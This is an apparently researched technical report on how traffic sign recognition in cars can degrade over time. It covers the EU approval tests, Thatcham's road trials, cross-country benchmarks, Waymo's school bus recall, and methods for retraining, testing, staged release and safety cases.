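A separate test checks how fast the car reads a sign. Testers put up at least three different speed limit signs that are not on the car's map, including an electronic one. The car must display each limit correctly within two seconds of passing the sign. The regulation forbids combining this test with the 400 km drive, though press accounts often merge the two. On the drive, the car only has to adopt a new limit within a "reasonable distance" of the point where it applies.

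Both tests leave out many of the conditions that change as signs age. The requirements apply only to signs that have no significant fading, lost reflectivity or other damage and are not covered by leaves, snow or dirt. They also exclude fog, heavy rain and blinding sunlight. A system could therefore get much worse at reading faded signs and still pass.

The scoring could also hide some legal changes. A displayed limit counts as correct if it matches either the legal limit or the response listed in the EU's catalogue of signs. If a country changes what a sign means but the catalogue still has the old entry, a car that follows the old rule would score as correct.

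### Three cars on British roads

According to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, Thatcham's team drove an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5 for more than three weeks, covering just over 4,500 miles. The team calculated accuracy over distance, as the EU does, and also recorded whether the display was right each time the limit changed. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, it ignored delays of up to two seconds.

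| Car | Correct share of distance | Correct share of limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The two measures differ because the distance between changes varies. For example, a 100 km drive might have ten stretches, each starting with a new limit. One is a 60 km motorway, two are 15 km country roads, and seven are short stretches through villages and roadworks, totalling 10 km. If the car shows the wrong limit on three of the short stretches, which together cover 4 km, it scores 96% by distance but 70% by changes. If it gets only the motorway wrong, it scores 40% by distance and 90% by changes.

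Thatcham's figures also give a rough idea of how long the errors lasted. Suppose every error starts at a change of limit. The average error then lasts for this fraction of the average distance between changes:

(1 − accuracy by distance) / (1 − accuracy by changes).

This is 0.087 / 0.257, or 34%, for the MG, 17% for the BMW and about 12% for the Tesla. So the Tesla made more errors than the BMW, but its errors tended to be shorter. It may have corrected them sooner, or made them on shorter stretches.

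Counting changes gives a village the same weight as a motorway, which makes sense for safety because people walk and cycle in villages. But neither measure reflects how far off the displayed limit is. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, told Auto Express that the Tesla was usually 10 mph too high or too low, whereas the BMW's errors were much larger. A score that gave more weight to large errors, or to displayed limits that are too high, might rank the two cars differently.

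Al-Ani also said the Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and with LED signs. Flicker could explain the trouble with LED signs, but the published accounts don't give a cause.

All three cars sometimes displayed limits of 5, 10, 15 or 100 mph, which do not legally exist in the UK. Signs with the lower numbers stand in car parks and on private land, so the cars may have read some of them correctly but applied them to the wrong road. Al-Ani recommends filtering out readings that fall outside each market's recognised limits (Awan, 2026, *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*). This would prevent a car with adaptive cruise control from braking hard for a 5 mph limit on a main road. However, like the cap on displayed limits in Czechia, the filter would need updates, and it wouldn't catch a 60 displayed in place of a 30.

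According to Autocar, Thatcham considers the three systems tested representative of only 10% of those in new cars. The press accounts also don't give the number of speed limit changes, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. With 500 independent changes per car (an illustrative number), the margin would be about 3.8 percentage points for the MG and 2.6 for the BMW, and chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap between the two cars.

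The MG's 91.3% is also not an approval result, because the approval test takes place on EU roads and Thatcham drove in the UK. Autocar and Awan both say ISA has been mandatory in the UK since 2024, but an RAC spokesman said at the time that it was not, in the RAC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*. He expected carmakers to fit it anyway, because leaving it out would add cost.

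Thatcham has a stake in this debate. Autocar's *Thatcham ends 22-year Euro NCAP partnership* describes it as insurer-backed and reports that it left the safety rating body Euro NCAP and launched its own field tests. It plans to use the ISA results in a risk rating for insurers. This stake is no reason to doubt the measurements, but others could check them if Thatcham published the routes and errors in full.

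### Accuracy across countries and rare signs

Thatcham's test covers only one country. Zhao and colleagues made a broader comparison, testing 19 models on TS-1M, their worldwide set of sign images. They used still images, so the results apply only to the classifier.

To find out how well a model copes with an unfamiliar country, the researchers trained it without that country's dataset or any other images from the same region, then tested it on that country. They did this for nine countries and for a tenth dataset that covers many countries.

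The table compares two of the models. ResNet50 is a standard image classifier. CLIP was originally trained to match pictures with text, and Zhao and colleagues then trained it further on signs.

| Test images | ResNet50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Full TS-1M test set | 92.6% | 95.3% |
| Germany, with its region left out of training | 94.9% | 94.3% |
| United States, with its region left out | 90.7% | 95.5% |
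| Poland, with its region left out | 84.6% | 97.2% |
| Average of all ten left-out datasets | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| Categories with fewer than 40 test images | 83.8% | 92.9% |
| Images smaller than 30 × 30 pixels | 87.7% | 93.1% |

The first and fifth rows use different test images, so they can't be used to measure how much accuracy a model loses in a new country. The German result can be roughly compared with the GTSRB competition, where a committee of networks trained on German signs reached 99.46%. Without German images in its training data, ResNet50 made more than nine times as many errors. Part of this gap may come from the choice of network and the longer list of categories, since a model with more categories to choose from can confuse a sign with more alternatives.

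CLIP's results may overstate how well it performs in unfamiliar countries. Those countries were excluded only from its training on signs, and CLIP had already learned from a huge collection of internet pictures that may well have included Polish roads. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that differences in earlier training could explain some of CLIP's advantage.

Rare categories were harder for both models, especially ResNet50. Every category has the same ratio of training to test images, so a category with fewer than 40 test images has fewer than about 180 training images, including altered copies. A newly introduced sign would start with far fewer.

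A developer could try to fill that gap with a written description of the new sign. Before it was trained on signs, CLIP classified only 6.6% of the test images correctly from the category names. Descriptions of the scene and the traffic rule raised this to 9.7%. A model already trained on several hundred sign types might do better with a description of one more.

The team also drove a test vehicle along 1.4 km of university roads. The system combined camera images with laser scans and placed 34 signs on a map, each with a predicted category and a generated text about the rule. The paper doesn't report accuracy or the number of missed signs for this drive. The drive shows that the system's parts can work together in a vehicle, but it can't confirm the benchmark scores.

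None of these comparisons measures change over time. Zhao and colleagues left out regions rather than years, and signs can differ far more between two countries than within one country over a decade. TS-1M can't be used to test for drift without a recording date for each image.

### Automated cars and school buses

In the United States, drivers generally must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, and wait until it turns off the lights and retracts the sign. From 2025, Waymo robotaxis repeatedly broke this rule.

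WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus in September 2025. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October. Its file also contains a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas. In early December, Waymo announced a voluntary recall in the form of a software update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that is correct, it doesn't measure how often the cars pass school buses illegally.

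Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted on 10 December. According to the report, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus moved off again while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out. The same passage mentions features that Waymo designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles.

This description suggests an error in planning, the part of the software that decides when to stop and go, more than in recognition, because a car that stops for the bus has probably detected something that requires it to stop. But a recognition error is still possible. The car would also move off too early if it lost track of the lights or the arm after stopping, for example because another vehicle blocked the view.

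The stop arm also shows how a correctly classified sign can lead to the wrong action. A car can drive on after stopping and giving way at an ordinary stop sign, but it must stay stopped for the same red octagon on a school bus. A test of classification accuracy would count "stop" as the correct label in both cases. A system that used this label and applied the ordinary rule at the bus would behave much as the filing describes, although the filing doesn't give this as the cause.

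The software dates make drift in the signs an unlikely explanation. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covers software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November. If Waymo set these dates correctly, an update introduced the fault. School buses had used flashing lights and stop arms for decades, so the signs had not changed.

American schools reopen around August, however, so Waymo's cars would have met many more school buses that month even with the same software. An outsider who saw only a sudden rise in violations could not tell whether a faulty update or the start of the school year caused it. Comparing the number of violations per stopped school bus for each software version would separate the two causes.

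It is unclear whether the update ended the problem. All the recalled vehicles had new software by 17 November, according to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. But the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened an investigation that covers an incident on 12 January 2026 and similar ones involving Austin's school buses. The agency puts the number of recalled vehicles at 3,067. It had not yet determined the probable cause when it published its account of the investigation. The update may have been incomplete, or the January incident may have had a different cause.

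### Errors at launch or errors that came later

Thatcham's results show how often three cars were wrong in 2026, but a single measurement can't show whether they had become worse. The MG, which missed 25.7% of limit changes, may have missed the same share when it left the factory. It may instead have missed 15% then and deteriorated since, or missed 35% and improved through updates.

The reported causes are also ambiguous. The Tesla's rural map may have been poor from the start, or it may have become outdated. Its trouble with LED signs may come from a camera that could never read them reliably, in which case label shift alone could have raised the total number of errors.

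Earlier ratings can't provide the missing baseline. Euro NCAP had already tested the 2024 MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, whose rating also covers the i5, and rated the speed assistance in both "adequate". Autocar reports that this assessment involved a 60-mile drive and further checks on a test track. A grade of "adequate" on one route can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 74.3% on another. Euro NCAP is now moving to drives of about 1,200 miles in at least three countries, which could provide better baselines if someone later repeats them with the same cars.

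None of the tests or investigations described here measured the same car or software again after a year or more. The EU approval test doesn't either, although the regulation requires carmakers to maintain the accuracy for 14 years.

### A test that would measure drift

Testers could keep one car of each model, leave its software and map unchanged, and drive the same route in the same month every year. Before each drive, people would have to recheck the legal speed limit at every point on the route. This would show whether the car's accuracy had fallen, but not why.

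To find the reason, the testers could replace one part at a time and repeat the drive within a few weeks. The error rates here are illustrative:

| Year of drive | Software | Map | Camera and windscreen | Limit changes displayed wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2026 | 2026 | New | 10% |
| 2029 | 2026 | 2026 | Three years old | 17% |
| 2029 | 2026 | 2029 | Three years old | 13% |
| 2029 | 2026 | 2029 | New | 12% |

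The 10% in the first row was there at launch. Of the 7 points added by 2029, the new map removes 4 and the new camera and windscreen remove 1. The remaining 2 points probably come from new signs, new rules or worn signs that the old software can't handle. The split may depend on the order of replacement. A new map may help less once the camera is clean, because the car then relies on the map less often. If the budget allows, the testers should try both orders.

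Driving the same route each year makes small changes much easier to detect. Suppose the share of wrong displays rises from 10% to 12%. If testers used a different random set of speed limit changes each year, they would need about 3,800 per drive for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level. On the same route, they can compare each location with itself. If the car newly fails at 3% of locations and newly succeeds at 1%, about 780 locations are enough.

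But a fixed list of locations would leave out the places where drift is most likely, such as a street that had no speed limit sign in 2026 and has one in 2029. So the testers should report two figures for each year, one covering the original locations and one covering all the speed limit changes now on the route.

Keeping the software unchanged is the hardest part, since many cars receive updates over the air and the testers would need the carmaker's help to block them. Alternatively, the carmaker could keep the raw camera recordings from each year and run the old software on them in a laboratory. Running a new release on the same recordings would also show how much it helps.

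Long trials with ordinary drivers are feasible. In the three-year Move UK project, staff of a London borough drove five Land Rovers for more than 8,000 hours during their normal work, while Bosch, Jaguar Land Rover and others used the cars to develop a way of testing automated driving systems. Business Car's *On the move towards autonomy* describes the aim as validating the test method, not measuring how sign recognition performance changes as the system ages. A similar fleet could serve both purposes if some cars kept their original software.

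As a smaller first step, Thatcham could drive the same three cars over its 2026 routes again in 2027 and record every software and map update in between. It would learn whether the cars were giving drivers more wrong speed limits than before, though it could not separate the effect of the updates from that of changes to the roads.

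## Updating the model after a detected change

Suppose the logs from a carmaker's fleet show that cars now report pedestrian zones at 200 places that had none a month earlier. The cause is a new cycle road sign for which the model has no label, but at first the developer has only the alarm. It has to find the cause and limit the harm while it works on a remedy, and the remedy must not cause new errors on other signs. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are illustrative.)

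### From alarm to diagnosis

A logging fault is the quickest explanation to check. The count would also rise if a server stored the same reports twice or if a map update deleted real pedestrian zones. The developer can count distinct cars as well as reports, compare the old map with the new one, and look at saved images from 30 of the places. If 28 of the images show the same unfamiliar sign, the alarm reflects a real change in the signs.

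Next, the developer sorts the reports by country, camera and software version. If 194 of the 200 places are in Slovakia, and cars with old and new cameras report them equally often, the camera is an unlikely cause. If nearly all the reports come from cars in several countries that have the same type of camera, the developer examines that camera first.

The developer also has to search its existing training images for cycle road signs. If the model labelled some of those images, it may have labelled these signs as "pedestrian zone". Unless someone corrects those labels, the next model will learn two different labels for the same sign.

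A labelled sample gives the error rate, but the harm depends on what the car does with the wrong label. The speed limit for vehicles in Slovak pedestrian zones is 10 km/h. If the car mistakes a cycle road sign for a pedestrian zone sign and the actual limit is 30 km/h, it displays a limit 20 km/h too low and gives the driver a needless warning. Adaptive cruise control that follows the displayed limit may brake hard in front of other traffic. The car also misses whatever rule the new sign imposes, which matters most in an automated vehicle.

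### Delay and interim measures

The number of misreadings before a remedy arrives is

cars × encounters per car per day × error rate × days.

If 100,000 cars each meet an affected sign once a day and misread it 5% of the time, there are 5,000 misreadings a day, or 450,000 if updating the model takes 90 days after the alarm. A 5% error rate might be realistic for a redesigned sign. If the model mislabels a new sign every time, the total is 9 million. The misreadings start when the sign goes up, so an alarm that takes 30 days to go off adds a third to either total.

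An interim measure can reduce this number before a new network is ready. If the developer changes a setting after five days and this prevents 80% of the remaining misreadings, the total for the 5% case falls from 450,000 to 110,000.

The simplest measure is to withhold the sign reading. For example, cars in Slovakia could ignore the label "pedestrian zone" unless the map also shows one. They would miss real pedestrian zones that the map doesn't show. Unless the developer blanks the display, it would also keep showing the previous speed limit, which may be wrong on the new street.

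The developer can instead rely on the map, after adding the new signs from the road authority's list. This doesn't help cars whose maps don't update online. A message can warn drivers that the car can't read the new sign, but drivers who see the message every day will probably stop reading it. For an automated vehicle, the developer can exclude the affected streets until the model is ready. This rules out some journeys, but it doesn't depend on a person noticing a message.

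### Choosing the remedy

Retraining is the right remedy for only some changes.

| What changed | Remedy | New training images | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of sign types | Reweight the class scores | None | The signs may look different too |
| The law, but not the signs | Change the rule table | None | Wrong date or country |
| The look of a known sign | Fine-tune or retrain | Needed | New errors on other signs |
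| A new sign type | Add a class and retrain | Needed | Confusion with similar signs |
| A new sign type without images | Match it to the official drawing | None | Low accuracy and slow answers |

Reweighting needs only one number per class, so the developer can send the correction to cars quickly. However, reweighting can't help with a sign the model has never learned.

For a concept change such as the Slovak junction rule, retraining would not help, because the correct label for a 50 sign is still "speed limit 50". The developer instead has to change the table that maps signs to speed limits. Each row could hold the country, the sign, the point where the limit ends, and the rule's start and end dates. If the ministry shortens the transition period, the developer changes one date. The developer still has to test the new table, for example on recorded drives that cross the border or run past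 midnight on the day of the change.

The model needs a new class for the cycle road sign, and images to train it. The developer can have cars upload images from every approach to the listed locations. Until there are enough real images, synthetic ones like those in the German dataset *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) can make up part of the shortage.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Fine-tuning trains an existing network further for a short time, mostly on new images. It is much faster than training from scratch, but it can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, where the network loses what it learned earlier because the new training overwrites the same weights.

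*One-Shot Domain Incremental Learning* (Esaki, Koide and Kutsuna, 2024), from a Toyota laboratory, studies an extreme case. Its motivating example is a test car that encounters a type of stop sign that is new to it, but the experiment used ordinary pictures from CIFAR-10. The researchers trained a network on that dataset without trucks, then updated it with truck pictures labeled "automobile". This resembles a sign redesign, where an old label gets a new picture. The update also used images from a store of 1,000 old ones.

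| Update | Trucks labelled correctly | Earlier types of image labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 truck pictures | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| One truck picture | 57.7% | 49.4% |
| One truck picture, with fixed averages | 96.0% | 93.4% |

After being updated with one truck picture, the network got worse even at recognising trucks. Esaki and colleagues traced the failure to batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network using their average and variance. The network stores running averages of both for use after training. Half of each training batch consisted of altered copies of the same truck, so the stored average shifted towards that picture and the stored variance shrank. Keeping the stored values from before the update prevented most of the damage.

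This fix worked less well on a set of aerial photographs, where it raised accuracy on the new type of image from 10.7% to 82.5% but lowered accuracy on the earlier types from 95.8% to 89.1%. A fall of almost seven points on existing signs would be unacceptable in a car. A carmaker with a large fleet can usually wait for more than one picture before updating its model, and the results with 1,000 pictures suggest that it should.

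Researchers who study forgetting often assume the old data is no longer available. A developer that has kept the old versions of its training set can retrain on all old and new images together. Muralidhara and colleagues note that forgetting, as their field defines it, does not arise in that case. But the retrained model can still make errors that the old one did not.

### New errors after full retraining

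A *negative flip* is an image that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as

NFR = (number of negative flips) / (number of test images).

The updated model's error rate equals the old model's error rate plus the negative flip rate (the share of images that change from right to wrong) minus the share that change from wrong to right. An update can therefore lower the overall error rate and still cause the model to misread signs that drivers expect it to read correctly.

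Negative flips occur even when the data stays the same. Yan and colleagues compared two networks of the same design, trained on the same large image collection from different random starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, but they differed on 10.4% of them. If each network is right on half of the images where they differ, replacing one with the other causes a negative flip on 5.2% of images and no change in accuracy. Sign classifiers make fewer errors, so the same effect will occur on a smaller scale.

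Adding classes makes the problem worse. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trained a network on some of the classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and then trained a new one on all of them. The error rate on the original classes rose from 33.3% to 40.4%. The negative flip rate, the share of images that the old network classified correctly and the new one got wrong, was 14.0%, so only about 7% changed from wrong to right. They suggest that each added class competes with the existing ones, which narrows the gap between the score of the right class and that of its closest rival. Adding a class for cycle road signs could therefore cause a model to misread some pedestrian zone signs that it previously read correctly.

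Developers can train a new network to make fewer negative flips, which are errors on images that the old network got right. In focal distillation, the new network is trained to match the old one's scores, with extra weight on the images that the old network got right. In one of Yan and colleagues' experiments, this reduced the negative flip rate from 6.4% to about 2.4%, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. An ensemble reduced the negative flip rate further, to 1.7%, but had about 15 times as many parameters, which is impractical in a car.

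Ricci and colleagues also add a bonus to the scores of new classes during training and remove it afterwards. The network therefore has to learn the old classes well enough to score them above the raised scores of the new ones. Together with distillation, this lowered errors on the original classes from 40.4% to 34.3%. But errors over all classes fell by only 0.6 percentage points, so errors on the new classes must have risen unless the original classes made up less than a tenth of the test. More errors on new classes could defeat the purpose of a release meant to add a sign.

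*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) also reports a high negative flip rate after training on an enlarged dataset. It counts flips on a fixed regression set, which a developer can build from the signs its current model reads correctly. The set should include blurred and dirty signs, because an update can also make the model less robust. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats this loss of robustness as a separate kind of regression, which ordinary test images may not reveal.

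### Matching a sign to its official drawing

A zero-shot method recognises a sign type without any training images of it. *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this with multimodal models, which accept both pictures and text. The model first describes the shape, colour and composition of each sign's official drawing. For pairs of signs that experts consider similar, it also describes the differences. To identify a sign in a photograph, the model describes the street, lists ten candidate signs and compares the photograph with the stored descriptions. Adding a new sign therefore requires only its drawing and, if it resembles another sign, a description of the difference.

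The best version, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, correctly classified 93% of German signs, 88% of Belgian signs and 97% of Chinese signs. It reached 89% and 85% on two Japanese city datasets that were unpublished, so the model could not have seen them in training. Without the descriptions, GPT-4o reached only 57% and 49% on those datasets, so most of the improvement came from the drawings and the extra context.

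These accuracies are too low for a speed display. The 7% error rate on German signs is about 13 times that of the trained committee that won the GTSRB competition, although the two tests used different selections of images. The zero-shot tests also used only pictures taken in sunny weather, and they may have been small. *Cross-domain Few-shot In-context Learning for Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier version of the method on 100 German, 125 Belgian and 101 Japanese images. The smallest set had 33 images, so a single image changed its accuracy by three points. Newer multimodal models may do better, but the developer would have to test them on its own signs.

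Speed is another limitation. The GPT-4o version took 1.2 seconds per sign, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 33 metres. The EU sign test allows two seconds, so this is fast enough only if signs appear one at a time. A model on a remote server also needs the connection to hold.

Running such a model in the car is harder still. Mishra and colleagues cite a production camera chip that performs 5 trillion operations a second, compared with up to 67 trillion for their test board. Even on that board, a recogniser based on CLIP was too demanding for the graphics processor, and it handled only 0.44 frames a second on the main processor. By contrast, adding a class to an ordinary classifier requires only one more row of weights in its last layer, about 2,000 numbers for a ResNet50.

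Zero-shot matching is therefore more useful on the developer's servers than in the car. It can search uploads for likely cycle road signs and suggest labels, which annotators then check. Even if it misses 15% of these signs, the developer gets a training set sooner, though the test set should still come from the list of locations.

### Acceptance rules by class and severity

Overall accuracy is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model. If accuracy on a sign that makes up 1% of cases falls from 99% to 95%, the model makes five times as many errors on that sign, but overall accuracy falls by 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 percentage points. An average gain of about 0.04 points on the other signs would offset that fall.

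Before seeing any results, the developer should set a maximum error rate for each class based on the consequences of an error. The table gives possible limits and how many independent signs of a class are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the new model meets each limit.

| Error | Highest acceptable rate | Signs needed if none is misread | Signs needed if two are misread |
|---|---|---|---|
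| Missed stop sign, or limit at least 20 km/h too high | 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,300 |
| Limit 10 km/h too high | 1% | 300 | 630 |
| Limit too low, or wrong warning sign | 3% | 100 | 210 |

A test that allows two errors requires about twice as many signs, but a good model is more likely to pass it. If the limit is 1% and a model's true error rate is 0.2%, the model has a 55% chance of reading all 300 signs correctly and an 87% chance of making at most two errors on 630. The developer has to choose one of these tests in advance, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if the developer tries the second only after the model fails the first.

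A separate rule should compare the new model with the old one on the same signs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 99% to 95% for one class of sign at the 5% significance level, the developer needs about 240 signs of that class. This assumes that the new model gets 4.5% of the signs wrong that the old one got right, and 0.5% right that the old one got wrong. For stop signs and the highest speed limits, a person should look at every sign that only the old model got right, regardless of the statistical result.

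Public test sets fall far short of these numbers. *Optimized Detection and Classification on GTRSB* (2024) reports that its network found 87% of the 180 test images in the "traffic signals" class. At 30 images per sign, those 180 images show only six physical signs.

There may also be too few examples of a new sign to test the model thoroughly. If Slovakia has only 200 cycle road signs, the developer can test the model on all of them, in daylight, at night and in rain, but the results still can't support a claim about signs that authorities later put up on other kinds of street. The developer could release the model with the new class but keep the car from braking for the new sign until more examples are available for testing.

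The developer also has to test the release in a moving car. When Mishra and colleagues moved their system from recorded video to the road, detection and tracking took 79% longer and classification took 60% longer. A network that barely runs fast enough on recorded video may be too slow in traffic.

### Releasing in stages and watching again

Even careful testing misses some faults, so the developer should limit how many cars a fault can reach. The developer can start in shadow mode, where the new model runs in the background and the car logs its predictions without using them. The car has little spare computing capacity for this, so the new model may have to run on only a small share of signs. Mishra and colleagues' system processed 16.2 frames a second on the road, only 8% above the 15 they consider necessary, and each extra sign crop took about 35 milliseconds to classify.

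Next, the developer might send the release to 1% of the cars for two weeks, then 10% for two weeks, then all of them. Suppose the new model has a fault that makes it misread another sign 2% of the time, and each car passes that sign ten times a day. The fault would cause 20,000 misreadings a day in 100,000 cars, but only 200 in the first 1%. The cars in each stage should be chosen at random from all countries and camera versions, because employees' cars around the head office, though easier to reach, would rarely encounter a Slovak cycle road.

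Staging also prolongs the original problem. In the example with 5,000 misreadings a day, the cars still waiting for the release would make about 132,000 misreadings during those four weeks, or 26,000 if the interim measure prevents 80% of them. Each car should therefore keep the interim measure until it receives the new model. The release should then remove the measure, because otherwise the car would keep ignoring pedestrian zones even though it can now tell the two signs apart.

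At each stage, the developer compares updated cars with cars not yet updated that pass the same signs in the same week, which removes the effect of season and traffic. If dangerous errors exceed a limit set in advance, the developer stops the release and restores the previous model. Once all the cars have the new model, the developer restarts monitoring with a new baseline, because the model's scores and embeddings have changed and the old baseline would trigger alarms about the update itself. The developer should also check that reports of pedestrian zones at the 200 places have stopped.

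### Cars without updates and cars with too many

Some cars never get the new model. They may have no data connection, their owners may decline updates, or their hardware may be too old to run the new network. Suppose 15% of the 100,000 cars are never updated and keep misreading the affected sign 5% of the time. They would make 750 misreadings a day, and after 600 days their total would pass the 450,000 that the whole fleet made in the 90 days before the remedy.

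The developer can offer these cars the update at their next service, but it should also plan for those that miss it. Each car stores the date of its software, so it could tell the driver when its sign data is out of date and eventually stop using sign readings to control speed. The developer has to build this rule into the first release because it can't add the rule later to cars it can't reach. The carmaker's obligations to the owners of these cars are partly a legal question.

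Updating too often can introduce new errors. Suppose each release misreads 1% of signs that the previous one read correctly, and corrects as many others. Average accuracy stays the same, but a driver who passes the same 20 signs on the way to work has an 18% chance of encountering at least one new error after any given release, and a 91% chance over twelve monthly releases. Frequent fine-tuning also gives the network more chances to forget what it learned earlier. *Class-Incremental Motion Forecasting* (2026), a paper on predicting how other road users will move, describes forgetting as particularly likely when a sequence of updates adds one class at a time. An update can also break the software that uses the model's output. The dates in Waymo's school bus recall suggest that an update introduced that fault.

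A carmaker can reduce both continued misreadings and new faults introduced by updates by updating different parts on different schedules. It can correct rule tables, maps and interim settings within days, because a person can read every changed line. It can release a new network once or twice a year after the full set of tests, and sooner only if the misreadings expected before the next planned release are serious enough to justify the risk of new faults.

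## Safety arguments, standards and legal duties after sale

Most of the evidence that a sign recogniser is safe comes from images recorded before the car was sold. Engineers organise this evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Drift can invalidate parts of that argument years later, so the carmaker needs to know which parts depend on the state of the roads and who has to check those parts. The law also imposes some duties after sale, which differ between speed assistance and automated driving.

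### A short safety case

Suppose a carmaker wants to argue that its ISA system is acceptably safe as a driver aid in the 12 countries where it sells the car. It divides this into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are illustrative.)

| Claim | Evidence at release | Does it rest on the data resembling the road? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's list of sign types is complete | Comparison with each country's sign decree | Yes |
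| The displayed limit is at least 20 km/h too high at fewer than 0.1% of signs | No such error among 3,000 recent signs chosen at random | Yes |
| The rule table gives the legal limit | Legal review and recorded test drives | Yes, but on the law more than the images |
| The runtime monitor catches at least half of all wrong readings | Labelled samples of flagged and unflagged signs | Yes |
| Drivers notice wrong limits and override them | Trial with 200 drivers | Partly |
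| Every car runs the approved software | Digital signature check | No |

The claim about drivers depends partly on the data because the people in the trial experienced the system's error rate that year. If errors become more common, drivers may stop paying attention to the display.

The audit of 3,000 signs describes the roads of 2026. To rely on it in 2029, the carmaker has to assume that cars still pass much the same signs. If drift makes that assumption false, the claim no longer follows from the evidence, even though the audit report is still accurate and every part of the car still works as designed.

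It takes very little change to break the claim about dangerous errors. Suppose the true rate is 0.03% on familiar signs, and the model overlooks a new type of sign every time, so that the display is dangerously high. If s is the share of new signs, the claim fails when

0.0003 × (1 − s) + s = 0.001, which gives s ≈ 0.0007.

Seven new signs in every 10,000 are therefore enough. A random sample would need about 4,300 signs to have a 95% chance of including at least one new sign.

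A change in the law, such as the end of Slovakia's transitional junction rule, can break the claim about the rule table overnight.

A claim can also lose its support and still be true. If the carmaker fits a new camera, the old audit does not cover the new cars, but their error rate may be just as low. A drift alarm therefore shows that the carmaker needs new evidence, which may or may not confirm the old claim.

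### Indicators, thresholds, owners and review dates

The carmaker can track a measurement for each claim in the safety argument to show when the evidence for that claim is weakening. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, calls these measurements safety performance indicators. Each one needs a threshold, a person who must act when the measurement crosses it, and a date for the next review.

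| Claim | Indicator | Threshold for action | Owner | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete list of sign types | Announced sign types with no class and no interim measure | One, 90 days before it takes effect | Traffic law specialist | November 2026, then monthly |
| Few dangerous errors | Limits at least 20 km/h too high among 10,000 labelled signs | Seven | Head of testing | January 2027, then quarterly |
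| Correct rule table | Rule changes with no tested table entry | One, 60 days before it takes effect | Traffic law specialist | November 2026, then monthly |
| Effective monitor | Share of wrong readings that the monitor flags | Below 55% | Monitor engineer | April 2027, then twice a year |
| Drivers override errors | Share of driving time with ISA switched off | 5 points above the share at release | Human factors expert | April 2027, then twice a year |
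| Approved software | Cars that fail the signature check | One | Head of security | Daily |

The threshold of seven errors balances false alarms against missed alarms. If the true error rate stays at 0.03%, the carmaker expects three errors among 10,000 signs and has about a 3% chance of finding seven or more. If the rate reaches the 0.1% limit, the chance is about 87%.

But an alarm at the limit comes too late, because the carmaker needs time to provide a remedy. If the rate rises by 0.005 percentage points a month and an update takes six months, the carmaker has to act at 0.07%. A single audit has only a 55% chance of raising the alarm when the rate is 0.07%. The indicators for new signs and rules are more useful because they are triggered by announcements rather than by errors drivers have already experienced. They still can't guarantee enough notice. Slovakia's cycle road signs would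 have crossed the 90-day threshold on the day the decree was published and required an interim measure at once.

A threshold for statistical distance is harder to set because distance doesn't correspond to a number of errors. Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist applied the SafeML distance measures to 23 classes of road object, such as pedestrians and vehicles, in *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*. They found that distance was related to accuracy. For example, the "barrier" class had the lowest accuracy, at 76%, and its distances also stood out. They suggest that a car could use distance to detect drift early, but acknowledge that someone still has to determine suitable thresholds. Their experiment could not supply a threshold for drift because the test images were a random half of the dataset's validation images and so contained no deliberate change over time.

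The carmaker should also decide in advance what to do when an indicator crosses its threshold. It might collect new evidence, switch the function off, or narrow the safety claim. For example, it could limit the claim to 11 countries and withhold sign readings in the twelfth until an update is ready.

### How the Carlton and Eshete profile scores drift

Carlton and Eshete score each risk in their register by adding its likelihood, from 1 (Unlikely) to 4 (Certain), to its impact, from 1 (Minor) to 3 (Major). They don't set indicators for individual risks. The entry closest to drift is "Distribution Shift Brittleness", in which a system misclassifies a sign because of vandalism, environmental conditions, ageing signs or similar causes, and this could lead to an accident.

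They rate this risk as Unlikely and Major, so it scores 1 + 3 = 4, and their response is "Watch". The profile requires a response plan only for High or Critical risks, which score 5 or more. If they had rated the likelihood as Possible, the score would have been 5 and the carmaker would have needed a plan.

There are reasonable arguments for "Unlikely". Most signs keep their design for decades, Valeo's system coped with a faded sign in Prague, and the weekly shift that Lu and colleagues measured hardly affected how the cars drove. No road test or investigation described earlier showed that a deployed recogniser had become less accurate with age. Developers of the automated vehicles that the profile covers also often choose and map the roads in advance.

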